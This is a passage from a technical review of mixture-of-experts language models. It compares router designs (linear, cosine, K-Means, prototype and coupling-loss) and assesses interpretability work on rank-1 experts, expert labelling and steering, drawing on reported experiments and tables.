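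As explained earlier, a router rescaled in this way selects experts the way a cosine router does, although the length of the hidden state still affects the mixing weights. Wu and colleagues, who don't call it a cosine router, found that it performed almost identically to the ordinary linear router. They show this in a graph of the training loss but don't quantify the difference. Their model is about ten times the size of those in the anchor study and was trained on more than 100 times as much text as the *Equifinality* models, so this is probably the best available evidence that ignoring vector length does little harm to performance.

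Their complete method, which also gives every router vector the same length, beat the ordinary linear router in a model of 11 billion parameters. Validation loss fell from 0.728 to 0.723 bits per byte, and average accuracy on seven harder benchmarks rose from 40.92% to 42.76%. Since rescaling alone brought no gain, the improvement must come mainly from tying the vectors to the experts' weights. This tie may be more useful for inspectability than the cosine, because it relates each router vector to what its expert computes. Neither an ordinary linear router nor a trained cosine router guarantees that relationship.

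## Routers built from averages of the tokens they receive

A prototype router ties each expert's router vector to tokens, whereas Wu and colleagues tied it to the expert's weights. In the simplest version, the vector is a running average of the hidden states recently sent to that expert, so a reader can illustrate it with real tokens whose hidden states are close to it. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router to test the theory that training already turns ordinary router vectors into rough summaries of the tokens their experts receive.

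### How training couples a router vector to its expert

The theory starts from the way an expert reads its input. Experts in most current models have the form

Eᵢ(x) = D · ( SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

G and U are the expert's two input matrices and D is its output matrix. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that mostly suppresses negative numbers. Each row of G or U has as many entries as x, and the expert uses the row only to compute its dot product with x. The router likewise uses wᵢ only to compute the score zᵢ = wᵢ · x.

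This fixes the direction of every gradient. If a vector v affects the loss L only through v · x, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = ( ∂L/∂(v · x) ) · x

which is a number times x. The gradient is therefore γᵢx for the router vector and δx for a row of the expert, where γᵢ and δ are numbers that depend on the prediction error and the rest of the layer. After many tokens, each of these vectors equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of the hidden states routed to expert i. The tokens in the two sums are the same and only the weights differ. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

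Coupling doesn't make a router vector and an expert row similar, because their updates can point in opposite directions along the same hidden state. For example, with a hidden state x = (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, a router vector at (1, 0) moves to (1.1, 0.05) if γᵢ is −0.5, and an expert row at (0, 1) moves to (−0.04, 0.98) if δ is 0.2. The router vector has moved towards x and the row away from it.

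AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, weakens the link further because it rescales each entry of a gradient separately, which changes the gradient's direction. It can also change a parameter whose current gradient is zero. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that under AdamW a shared history makes alignment likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The sum for one expert also excludes tokens routed to other experts only if the scores of unselected experts don't affect the output. This is true when the model computes the mixing weights from the selected scores alone. If it takes the softmax over all experts, as Switch Transformers do, every score affects the selected expert's weight, so every router vector receives some gradient from every token.

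### Tests in trained models

If a router vector and its expert learn from the same tokens, a token that scores high for an expert should also produce a large response inside it. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the last token of each of 1,000 English Wikipedia titles. For each selected expert, they recorded the router score and the lengths of Gx and Ux, which measure the expert's initial response to the token. They standardised the values within each layer and expert so that experts with generally large responses could not create the pattern. In all three models, the median lengths of both Gx and Ux rose with the router score.

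A more demanding comparison, testing whether an expert responds more strongly to the tokens the router sends it than to other tokens, gave mixed results. The table gives the difference between selected and unselected cases in standard deviations, averaged over layers, and the number of layers where the difference was positive.

| Model | Gate matrix (G) | Up matrix (U) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
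| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

OLMoE fits the theory throughout. In each of the two larger models, one matrix fits and the other shows almost no difference. The strength of an expert's response therefore only partly indicates whether the router chose it.

The relationship also changes during training. In OLMoE it was already present at 5,000 steps, the earliest checkpoint tested. It weakened after 20,000 steps but stayed positive through the last checkpoint, at 1.22 million steps. A 1-billion-parameter model that Ahrac and colleagues trained showed a similar early rise and partial decline. When they shuffled the pairing of router vectors and experts within each layer of that model, the correlation was lower. This control matters because a hidden state with a larger norm could increase both the score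 and the response for any pairing.

Their removal experiment tested whether experts use the information that the router reads. In one OLMoE layer at a time, they let the router choose as usual and then subtracted from each selected expert's input the part that lies along its router vector:

x′ = x − (x · wᵢ) wᵢ / |wᵢ|²

The choice of experts and their weights stayed the same, so any rise in loss had to come from what the experts computed. For comparison, parts were also removed along 32 other directions, derived from the same expert's input matrices and made perpendicular to the router vector. The table shows the rise in loss for six of the 16 layers, numbered from 1.

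| Layer | Router direction removed | Median of 32 controls | Router's rank among 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.0028 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.0892 | 0.0016 | 2 |
| 13 | −0.0017 | 0.0014 | 33 |
| 14 | 0.1276 | 0.0057 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.1778 | 0.1118 | 5 |

In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction did between 1.6 and 54 times as much damage as the median control. In layer 13, removing it slightly improved prediction. The router direction ranked among the five most important directions in 14 layers, but first only in layer 14.

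The controls do not rule out the size of the removed component as an explanation. A linear router selects experts whose router vectors have a high dot product with the input, so a selected expert's input tends to have an unusually large component along its router vector. Removing a larger component does more damage whatever its direction, and the controls were not matched for size. The experiment shows that experts in most layers rely on the component the router uses, but not that they rely on it more than on other components of equal size.

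### What load balancing does to the router vectors

An auxiliary balance loss makes each router vector a less faithful record of the tokens its expert processed. The loss depends on the average probability of every expert, so every router vector receives a gradient from every token, including tokens its expert never processed. Ahrac and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from the same starting values, one with an auxiliary loss and one with the bias rule, and measured the average cosine between pairs of router vectors. In the first, middle and last MoE layers, it was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias rule.

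They attribute the similarity to the nonzero average hidden state. If every router vector receives a multiple of every hidden state, the vectors can all gain a component in the direction of this average and become more alike.

The balance loss alone would not do this under plain gradient descent, however. Its gradient for expert j is proportional to

pⱼ ( fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ ) x

where pᵢ is the probability for this token and fᵢ the expert's share of the batch. These terms add up to zero over the experts. In the earlier example, where every token goes to expert 1 and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the multiples of x are 0.67, −0.49 and −0.18 after multiplying by the number of experts. A training step moves expert 1's vector away from x and the other two towards it, and leaves the average of the three vectors where it was.

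Only the model with the auxiliary loss had a z-loss, which penalizes large scores. A z-loss pushes all the router vectors away from x whenever the exponentials of the scores add up to more than 1. It is therefore a plausible source of the shared part, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the balance loss.

Other evidence suggests that a balance loss need not make router vectors alike. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, trained an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a balance loss and found an average absolute cosine of only 0.15 between its router vectors. They don't mention a z-loss. Training without one would fit the explanation above, but their code builds on OLMoE's, whose published recipe includes a z-loss, so they may have used one.

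A component shared by all the router vectors adds the same amount to every expert's score for a given token, so it changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights. But it makes the vectors look alike when someone compares them by eye or by cosine similarity. Subtracting the average router vector from each one removes the shared component and leaves the decisions of a linear softmax router unchanged.

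### The K-Means router, step by step

Ahrac and colleagues reasoned that if training mostly makes router vectors summarise their experts' tokens, an explicit summary should do nearly as well. Their K-Means router takes its name from a standard method that groups data points around averages called centroids. Each expert has a centroid cᵢ, and the router scores a token by

sᵢ = cos(cᵢ, x) + bᵢ

It selects the k experts with the highest scores. The program then averages the hidden states that each expert received in the current batch and moves the centroid slightly towards that average, x̄ᵢ:

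cᵢ ← 0.99 cᵢ + 0.01 x̄ᵢ

The bias bᵢ changes by 0.001 per step under the bias rule described earlier. No gradient reaches the centroids or the biases, so the router has no trained parameters. The anchors in Ternovtsii and Bilak's cosine router, by contrast, are trained vectors.

Suppose two experts have centroids (2, 0) and (0, 2), both biases are zero, and each token goes to one expert. A batch contains the tokens (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5).

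| Token | Cosine with centroid 1 | Cosine with centroid 2 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| (0, 5) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

Expert 1 received only (4, 3), so its centroid becomes 0.99 × (2, 0) + 0.01 × (4, 3) = (2.02, 0.03). Expert 2's tokens average (1.5, 4.5), so its centroid becomes (0.015, 2.025). Expert 2 received more than an even share, so its bias falls to −0.001 while expert 1's rises to 0.001. If the token (3, 4) appears again, it scores 0.613 for expert 1 and 0.803 for expert 2, so it still goes to expert 2.

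With a factor of 0.99, 69 updates replace half of a centroid's content, and less than 1% of it is older than 500 updates. So a centroid in a finished model describes the tokens its expert received near the end of training. A trained router vector is harder to interpret as a summary because it can contain traces of much older tokens, and training may have subtracted some of them.

### What the K-Means router costs

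Ahrac and colleagues compared four routing rules in Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter design, which has nine MoE layers. Each layer has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which run per token. They trained one model per rule, each on 50 billion tokens. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an even share, averaged over layers.

| Routing rule | Training perplexity | C4 | The Pile | Busiest expert's excess |
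|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, auxiliary loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 11.82 | 52.6% |
| Linear, bias rule and per-sequence loss | 15.03 | 20.44 | 11.77 | 10.2% |
| Linear, bias rule only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 11.76 | 8.4% |
| K-Means | 15.40 | 21.01 | 12.09 | 3.7% |

The K-Means router balanced the load best but had the highest loss. Compared with the linear router under the same bias rule, its loss was 0.026 nats higher on the training text, 0.029 on C4 (a collection of web pages) and 0.028 on The Pile. This gap is more than twice the 0.012 nats between linear and cosine routers with similar parameter counts in the *Equifinality* experiments. The three linear routers here differ by at most 0.007 nats on any of the texts, so the gap is probably real, although each rule was run only once.

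Cosine scoring may explain some of it, but earlier evidence suggests only a small part. The mixing weights could be another cause. The K-Means score formula has no temperature, so if the model turns these scores directly into weights, the six selected experts get nearly equal weights on most tokens. A linear router can give one expert far more weight than the others.

Ahrac and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that averages capture a substantial part of what routers learn. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare against a router that learns nothing, which they did not train. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's much smaller models, fixed random router vectors raised the loss by 0.032 nats over learned ones, about the same increase that Ahrac and colleagues found with the K-Means router. A random router may raise the loss more with larger experts, but until someone tests one in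 this design, we can't tell from a gap of 0.03 nats how much of what routers learn is captured by averages.

### Which tokens it predicts worse

An average should represent common tokens well, but it should represent rare tokens and tokens between two experts' groups poorly. Ahrac and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing the K-Means model with the linear model under the bias rule on 6.9 million held-out tokens.

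The K-Means model's loss on the rarest tenth of target tokens was 0.061 nats higher, about twice the overall gap. The difference disappeared on the most frequent tokens. This is only indirect evidence for the prediction, because the test groups results by the rarity of the next token, while the router receives the current one. Rare words probably tend to follow unusual contexts, but the test doesn't separate the effect of a rare target from that of an unusual context.

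To identify tokens that fall between groups, they used the difference between the sixth and seventh highest scores, averaged over layers. A small difference means that the last selected expert scored only slightly higher than the first rejected one. The K-Means model's extra loss was 0.044 nats on the tenth of tokens with the smallest differences and 0.016 on the tenth with the largest. To check that borderline tokens were not simply harder for every model, they compared the two learned routers on the same sets of tokens and found that the gap between them stayed flat. Averages therefore seem to handle borderline tokens worse than trained vectors do.

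Prototypes illustrate typical tokens best, so they are less useful for explaining surprising routing choices, which often involve rare or borderline tokens.

### Latent Prototype Routing

In *Latent Prototype Routing*, Yang (2025) proposed an earlier router based on prototypes, mainly to balance the load across experts. The router uses a small nonlinear encoder to reduce the hidden state to 16 numbers, then compares the result with each expert's prototype, which has the same length. Training adds a diversity loss that pushes the encoded tokens apart, an alignment loss that pulls the prototypes towards the tokens that match them, and a third loss that keeps the encoded tokens close to a standard normal distribution.

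Yang also describes a moving-average update like the K-Means router's, but according to the appendix, it was switched off in the tested models, which relied on the alignment loss instead. The prototypes in those models are therefore trained vectors that a loss ties to tokens, so the results don't show how running averages perform.

The tests used models of 600 million parameters with 128 experts per layer, eight of them active. The Gini coefficient measures imbalance, from 0 when all experts receive the same number of tokens to 1 when a few receive everything. The last row is for prototypes that start as random vectors of length 1.

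| Base design | Loss, ordinary router | Loss, prototypes | Gap in nats | Gini, ordinary | Gini, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 3.683 | 3.747 | 0.064 | 0.635 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.673 | 3.720 | 0.047 | 0.790 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 | 3.666 | 3.697 | 0.031 | 0.707 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3, unit-length start | 3.666 | 3.685 | 0.019 | 0.707 | 0.057 |

All four prototype models predicted text worse than their baselines, with perplexities about 2% to 7% higher, although Yang concludes that the method solves imbalance without compromising quality. Training was also very short. Yang reports 1 billion tokens in the main text but 100 million in the appendix, and even the larger figure is a fiftieth of what the K-Means model received.

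The improvement in balance is probably overstated. The DeepSeek-style baseline was the most unbalanced model even though it used the bias rule. In longer experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Ahrac and colleagues, the same rule kept the busiest expert within 4% to 8% of an even share. The baseline's biases may not have had enough steps to take effect.

Smaller runs tested the three losses separately. Without the alignment loss, the test loss fell slightly, from 4.86 to 4.83, while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.06 to 0.115. If single runs are precise enough to show such small differences, tying the prototypes to tokens improved balance but made prediction slightly worse. Removing the diversity loss was far more harmful, raising the test loss to 5.01 and the Gini coefficient to 0.716.

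The encoder adds a step to interpreting the router. As shown earlier, a projected cosine router ranks experts like a linear router with different vectors, but a router with a nonlinear encoder can't be rewritten this way. With only 16 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in magnitude, so a moderate match between a token and a prototype is weak evidence that they are related.

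### A loss that ties router vectors to experts

Lv and colleagues kept the ordinary linear router and added a loss that strengthens the coupling. They use each router vector as a stand-in for the tokens its expert receives. During training, they feed every router vector through the gate matrix of every expert and measure the length of the result. Write Mᵢⱼ for the response of expert j to expert i's router vector. With n experts, the expert-router coupling loss is

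(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [ max(Mᵢⱼ − αMᵢᵢ, 0) + max(Mⱼᵢ − αMᵢᵢ, 0) ]

The loss is zero when each expert responds most strongly to its own router vector and each router vector gets its strongest response from its own expert, both by a margin that α sets. Suppose there are two experts with M₁₁ = 4, M₁₂ = 3, M₂₁ = 5 and M₂₂ = 6. At α = 1, one condition fails because expert 1 responds more strongly to expert 2's router vector (5) than to its own (4), and the loss is 1/4. At α = 0.5, the conditions are stricter and the loss rises to 1.5.

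Before feeding in a router vector, Lv and colleagues multiply each of its entries by a random factor so that it represents a region of similar tokens. They limit this noise so that the vector stays closer to its original position than to any other router vector. Without the noise, much of the benefit disappeared. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the batch. It slowed training by 0.2–0.8% and adds no computation to the finished model.

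Unlike the prototype routers, this method improved performance. Lv and colleagues trained models of 15 billion parameters with 256 experts per layer, eight active, with and without the loss. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Test | Ordinary | With coupling loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| C-Eval | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| AGI-Eval | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| BBH | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| MATH | 25.7 | 26.1 |
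| GSM8K | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.1 |

The average gain is 1.3 percentage points. All eight tests improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the table gives only one result per model and no perplexity. A graph for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens shows that the loss also raised average accuracy on ten easier tasks. An alternative called Autonomy-of-Experts did even better. It has no router. Every expert partly processes each token, and the model continues with the experts that respond most strongly. The choice is therefore based directly on the experts' own activity, but the method took 1.6 times as many training hours and 1.3 times as much memory.

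Lv and colleagues also measured coupling in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. They had to raise α to 5 to bring its coupling loss to zero in every layer, which lets an expert respond almost five times as strongly to another expert's router vector as to its own. They conclude that ordinary routers and experts are only weakly coupled. This result and the apparently conflicting one from Ahrac and colleagues can both be true, because an expert can respond more to tokens with higher scores and still respond less than its neighbours do. Ahrac's main test compares one expert's responses to different tokens, while the coupling loss also compares different experts' responses to the same vector.

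The same measurements help explain why cosine and linear routers perform similarly. In 10 of the ordinary model's 12 layers, the standard deviation of the router vectors' lengths was only 7–11% of their mean. When lengths vary so little, ignoring them rarely changes which expert scores highest.

### Specialization against performance

The setting α controls how distinct the experts become. A lower α forces a larger difference between an expert's response to its own router vector and its response to the others. Lv and colleagues tried values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the models with 64 experts. All four beat the ordinary model, but the loosest, 1.0, did best, and overly strict values lowered accuracy. The gain over the ordinary model was small at α = 2 and almost absent at α = 3. In the 15-billion-parameter model with 256 experts, the best value was 0.5.

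The proposed explanation for the trade-off is that a layer combines eight experts for each token, so the available experts must include eight that together handle that token well. A small pool of highly specialised experts may not cover every case, whereas a larger pool can. This is plausible, but the larger model was also twice as deep, so the number of experts may not be the only reason its optimum differed.

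Specialization here means that the experts respond differently to the router vectors. Nobody checked whether a person could say what each expert does, so the trade-off doesn't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using experts that people can describe. It does suggest that making experts as specialized as possible would reduce accuracy, at least with 64 experts.

### What a prototype adds to an explanation

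A running average gives a literal meaning to the statement that a token resembles those its expert usually receives. Since cᵢ is a weighted average of past hidden states xₜ, with positive weights aₜ, its dot product with a new token is

cᵢ · x = Σ aₜ (xₜ · x)

apart from a negligible trace of the starting value. The score is thus an average similarity to real tokens, scaled by two lengths and shifted by the bias. Someone who had stored those tokens could list the ones that contributed most. For a trained router vector a similar sum exists, but its weights can be negative and AdamW distorts it, so nearby tokens are only suggestive.

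The average can still misrepresent the tokens an expert receives. If an expert receives two unrelated groups of tokens, around (1, 0) and (0, 1), its centroid is (0.5, 0.5). A token at (1, 1) then has a cosine of 1 with the centroid, but only 0.71 with either group. The tokens closest to a centroid may therefore belong to neither of the expert's main groups. A list of examples should include a random sample of the expert's tokens as well as the closest ones.

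Centroids also contain whatever component all hidden states share. For example, if two centroids are (3, 0, 12) and (0, 3, 12), where the last entry is the shared part, a token at (2, 1, 12) has cosines of 0.993 and 0.974 with them. Without the shared entry, the cosines would be 0.894 and 0.447. With it, a difference of 0.02 in the biases is enough to reverse the choice. At 0.001 per step, this takes ten batches in which one bias rises and the other falls. In such a layer, the biases could decide many close cases, and the tokens nearest each centroid would not explain those choices.

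None of these three papers tested whether prototypes help anyone predict routing. Ahrac and colleagues describe their router as a constructive test of the coupling theory rather than a practical design, and they published neither lists of nearest tokens nor human ratings. Yang measured loss and balance, and Lv and colleagues measured accuracy and the geometry of the experts.

The closest thing to such a test uses ordinary routers. As one of their baselines, Lasy and colleagues collected passages with tokens routed to an expert, ranked them by router score, had a language model write a description of the expert from them, and scored it with the detection test described earlier. The same procedure would work on a K-Means router if the passages were ranked by cosine to the centroid. Herbst and colleagues also obtained high scores for descriptions of experts behind ordinary routers, often above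 0.9 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, although on an easier test. A prototype router would have to yield better descriptions than an ordinary one on the same passages to justify a loss of about 0.03 nats.

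## Making experts small enough to describe

Every router described so far compares a token with an expert, and the result explains little if nobody can say what that expert does. Lasy and colleagues describe an expert in an existing model that responds to both C preprocessor directives and the names of herbs and spices. A reader could easily look up a token's cosine with that expert's router vector, but a value of 0.9 wouldn't show which role the token matched.

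Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so some experts must handle several. If the layer had more, smaller experts, each might have a single role that can be described briefly.

The best early support comes from image classification. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that in a model with 32 experts, one expert processed gators, limousines and a quilt. They tested each expert by removing its contribution and recording which image classes lost accuracy. An expert is monosemantic, meaning that it serves a single concept, if only one class loses accuracy, and polysemantic if several unrelated classes do. Average polysemanticity fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. This result may not carry over to language models, which don't have a fixed list of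 classes to divide among their experts.

### Superposition inside experts

Neural networks often represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so features that share neurons seldom interfere. Superposition also makes individual neurons hard to label.

Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition in toy models with 100 features, ten experts and a hidden dimension of ten. They trained 100 models with each of two initialization methods, giving 1,000 experts per method. Experts that represented more features monosemantically ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but far more often than other experts when their own features were present. The one exception was that, under one initialization method,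 usage dropped for experts with four such features. In these models, the features an expert represents monosemantically largely match the inputs the router sends it.

Lasy and colleagues add that experts in this toy setting were more monosemantic than comparable dense models (ordinary models without experts). But they object that the measure describes an expert's weights and reveals little about the router's decisions. Features compete for space only with others in the same expert, so it helps if the router groups features that rarely occur together. An expert could then represent spices and preprocessor directives in separate directions, even though no single phrase would describe its role. The toy features have no meanings, so the experiment can't show whether the features in an expert are related in meaning.

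Herbst and colleagues found that, in twelve real models, individual units inside experts tend to respond to one concept, and that this tendency is clearer when fewer experts run at once. This finding fits the toy result and is open to the same objection.

### Experts that read and write one direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, study the smallest possible experts, the single-neuron ones from their *Equifinality* models. Each expert holds two vectors. It takes the dot product of the hidden state with dᵢ, passes the result through SiLU, and multiplies the second vector, uᵢ, by the number that comes out:

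Eᵢ(x) = SiLU(dᵢ · x) uᵢ, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Ternovtsii and Bilak call this a rank-1 expert because each of its two matrices is reduced to a single vector. If d = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the hidden state (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with d and gives an output of (0, 1.76), while (1, 5) has a dot product of 1 and gives (0, 0.73). For any token, this expert can only add a multiple of u, or subtract at most 0.28 times u when the dot product is negative.

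To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak examine how uᵢ affects the model's predictions. A language model scores each vocabulary entry by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with that entry's vector in the unembedding matrix. The dot products of uᵢ with the same vectors show which words the expert promotes. Suppose the vectors for "before", "after" and "London" are (0.2, 0.9), (0.1, 0.8) and (0.9, −0.1). The expert above has u = (0, 1), so it changes their scores in proportion to 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1, and someone would label it an expert for time words. Ternovtsii and Bilak took the method from earlier work on ordinary feed-forward networks and call the list of labels a Semantic Dictionary.

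These are some of the clearer examples, with layers numbered from 0:

| Layer | Top words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | six, three, four, five, eight | Cardinal numbers |
| 5 | London, Paris, Berlin, Rome | European capitals |
| 6 | trouble, pain, disease, surgery | Medicine and adversity |
| 7 | before, after, prior, earlier | Order in time |
| 7 | Moreover, Indeed, Furthermore | Discourse connectives |

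Most experts are less clear. After reading the top ten words of all 8,192 experts in a trained model, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged about 15% to be clearly monosemantic and 65% moderately polysemantic. Another 12% mostly collected very common tokens and tokenizer artifacts. The remaining 8% took one kind of input and produced a different kind of output, such as taking verb stems and producing suffixes. They don't report how often two readers would agree on these judgments. An automatic method that grouped experts by the meaning of their top words left 73.5% of them ungrouped, which is at least consistent with the manual count.

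Ternovtsii and Bilak nevertheless describe rank-1 experts as "monosemantic by construction". Each rank-1 expert has only one input direction and one output direction, but a single output direction can promote unrelated words. In the toy vocabulary, an expert with u = (1, 1) would raise "before" by 1.1, "after" by 0.9 and "London" by 0.8. Experts can't be smaller than rank 1, so a layer that still has polysemantic experts would need more experts or a different kind of training.

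The labels are only partly reproducible. Ternovtsii and Bilak matched each expert in one training run to the expert in a second run with the most similar top 20 words. The average overlap was 0.15 for models that run 12 experts at once, or about five shared words out of 20. They call this roughly 500 times the chance level, but they calculated that level for one random pair, while their matches were the best among 1,024 candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the best match among that many random word lists would usually share one word, an overlap of about 0.026, so the measured overlap is about six times what chance would give.

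A label based on uᵢ also describes what the expert writes, but the router chooses experts before they write anything. The cosine between the reading and writing vectors was below 0.2 in magnitude for 62% of the experts and above 0.8 for none. Readers can therefore learn from the label "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome" which tokens the expert makes more likely, but not which tokens the router sends to it. Those might be "in" or "visited" rather than the names of cities.

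Ternovtsii and Bilak offer separate evidence about which tokens experts receive. In the first layer, 77 experts strongly favoured function words, which made up over 98% of the tokens sent to the most specialised of them. One of them grouped "both" and "each" with the much more common "were" and "are", so word frequency alone can't explain the grouping. In one test of context, the word "bank" went to largely different experts in a sentence about a muddy river than in one about a central bank. The two sets of four experts initially shared one expert.

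### Steering, blocking and rewriting an expert

If an expert's label is correct, forcing the model to use that expert should make the words on the label more likely, and blocking it should make them less likely. To steer a token towards an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak add the expert's router vector to the token's position in the 64-dimensional routing space and rescale the sum to length 1. For example, a token at (1, 0) steered towards a router vector at (0, 1) moves to (0.71, 0.71), and its cosine with that vector rises from 0 to 0.71. To block an expert, they set its score so low that the router can't select it.

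The table shows how much the total probability of each category's words changed on prompts chosen to suit that category. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how much blocking changed the predictions for all words.

| Category | Steering | Blocking | KL divergence after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +191% | −33.7% | 0.139 |
| Places | +41% | −23.2% | 0.512 |
| Cardinal numbers | +63% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
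| Discourse connectives | +7% | −0.4% | 0.000 |

Blocking had almost no effect in two of the four categories, numbers and connectives, because, according to Ternovtsii and Bilak, the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Forcing the experts to run evidently makes the model more likely to produce such words, but on these prompts it produced them without those experts. Their labels therefore correctly describe what the experts can do, but don't show how the model usually works.

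The expert for places changed the predictions almost four times as much overall as the expert for time, even though the probability of place words fell less than that of time words. Much of the place expert's effect must have been on something other than the total probability of place words.

Blocking a random expert changed nothing in any category, but this is a very weak control. At most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so a randomly chosen expert has about a 1% chance of being active. A fairer control would block another expert that the router had selected. Rewriting an expert gives better evidence because it leaves that layer's routing unchanged. When Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the writing vector of the expert for places, the probability of place words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts.

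Steering towards time worked on nearly all of 44 varied prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for", and raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%. The median increase for places was 56% over 39 prompts. Six other categories that Ternovtsii and Bilak found from the labels rose by between 3% (social words) and 71% (emotional words). Percentage increases look largest when the starting probability is low. On prompts that suited time words, steering raised their probability from 0.17 to 0.49.

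Steering also changes the scores of every other expert in the layer, so the target expert alone may not account for the effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak saw this when they steered towards two experts at once. Time words rose by 567% with one target, but by only 41% when they added a second target in the same layer, and by 513% when the second target was in a different layer.

### Can roles be read from the router vectors?

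Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated the interventions on a model with a linear router and found comparable steering. Place words rose by up to 293% with the linear router, and time words rose by up to 107% with the cosine router. The categories differ, so these numbers don't show which router is easier to steer. To steer the linear router, they added a constant to one expert's score. They call this effective but opaque, though it is arguably the cleaner intervention because it doesn't change the other experts' scores.

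Ternovtsii and Bilak's remaining argument for the cosine router is that a reader can see an expert's role directly in its router vector, whereas a linear router requires running test prompts to find the right expert. But the labels in the Semantic Dictionary come from the experts' writing vectors uᵢ, not from the router, and they searched these labels to find the experts for six of their steering categories. A model with rank-1 experts and a linear router has the same kind of vectors, so projecting them onto the vocabulary would label its experts the same way, without test prompts.

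The automatic grouping is also based on each expert's writing vector. It clusters expert "centroids", a word the paper usually uses for router vectors, but here a centroid is the average of the embeddings of an expert's top ten words, which come from the writing vector.

The router vectors have 64 entries and are not labeled with words. One could use the projection matrix, as shown earlier, to convert them to directions in the hidden state and compare those with the vocabulary. A linear router's vectors need no conversion because they already have as many entries as the hidden state.

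One result suggests that a router vector's position carries little information about its expert's output. Blocking the time expert alone reduced time words by 33.7%, and blocking up to 99 of its neighbours as well had no further effect (33.4%). If experts close together in the routing space had similar roles, some of those neighbours should have promoted time words too. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't report a direct test of whether experts with similar router vectors also have similar output labels.

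### What single-neuron experts cost

Rank-1 experts predict text considerably worse than a dense model of the same size. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained two dense models for comparison, one with as many parameters as their cosine model and one with as many active neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 12 | 12 | 34.49 |
| Rank-1 experts, cosine router | 1,024 | 12 | 33.93 |
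| Rank-1 experts, linear router | 1,024 | 12 | 32.76 |
| Wide dense model | 1,120 | 1,120 | 29.36 |

The wide dense model and the cosine model both have 84.7 million parameters, but the dense model's loss is 0.145 nats lower. That gap is more than ten times the 0.012-nat difference between cosine and linear routers with similar parameter counts. The dense model also uses 1,120 neurons per token, compared with 12 for the cosine model, which is about 93 times as much feed-forward computation.

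Most of this gap comes from running so few neurons per token. Replacing the cosine router with a linear one recovers only about a quarter of it, mostly because the linear router has more parameters, and leaves the model 0.110 nats behind the wide dense model. Any sparse model that does so much less computation should be expected to predict worse, so the gap isn't all due to making the experts easy to label.

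The comparison with the narrow dense model is more troubling for rank-1 experts. Choosing from 1,024 neurons instead of using a fixed 12 lowered the loss by only 0.016 nats with the cosine router, or 0.008 if we use its average over three training runs. With the linear router, the reduction was 0.051 nats.

The factor of 93 also leaves out the router, which needs more computation than such small experts. Twelve rank-1 experts need 24,576 multiplications per token in each layer, while the cosine router needs about 131,000 to project the hidden state and compare it with 1,024 router vectors. With the router included, the dense layer does roughly 15 times as much computation as the cosine layer, but only about twice as much as the linear one. Despite doing more computation, the wide dense model trained faster, taking 3.9 hours on one graphics card compared with 7.4 for the cosine model.

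There is little evidence on how much the size of the experts contributes to the drop in accuracy. In short early runs with 512 neurons per layer, 48 of them active, 64 experts of eight neurons had a loss 0.019 nats lower than 128 experts of four. But in the fully trained models, increasing expert size from one neuron to two raised perplexity from 33.93 to 34.92. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated only the fully trained model with single-neuron experts, which reached perplexities of 34.35 and 34.37 with two other seeds.

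### MONET and its 262,144 experts

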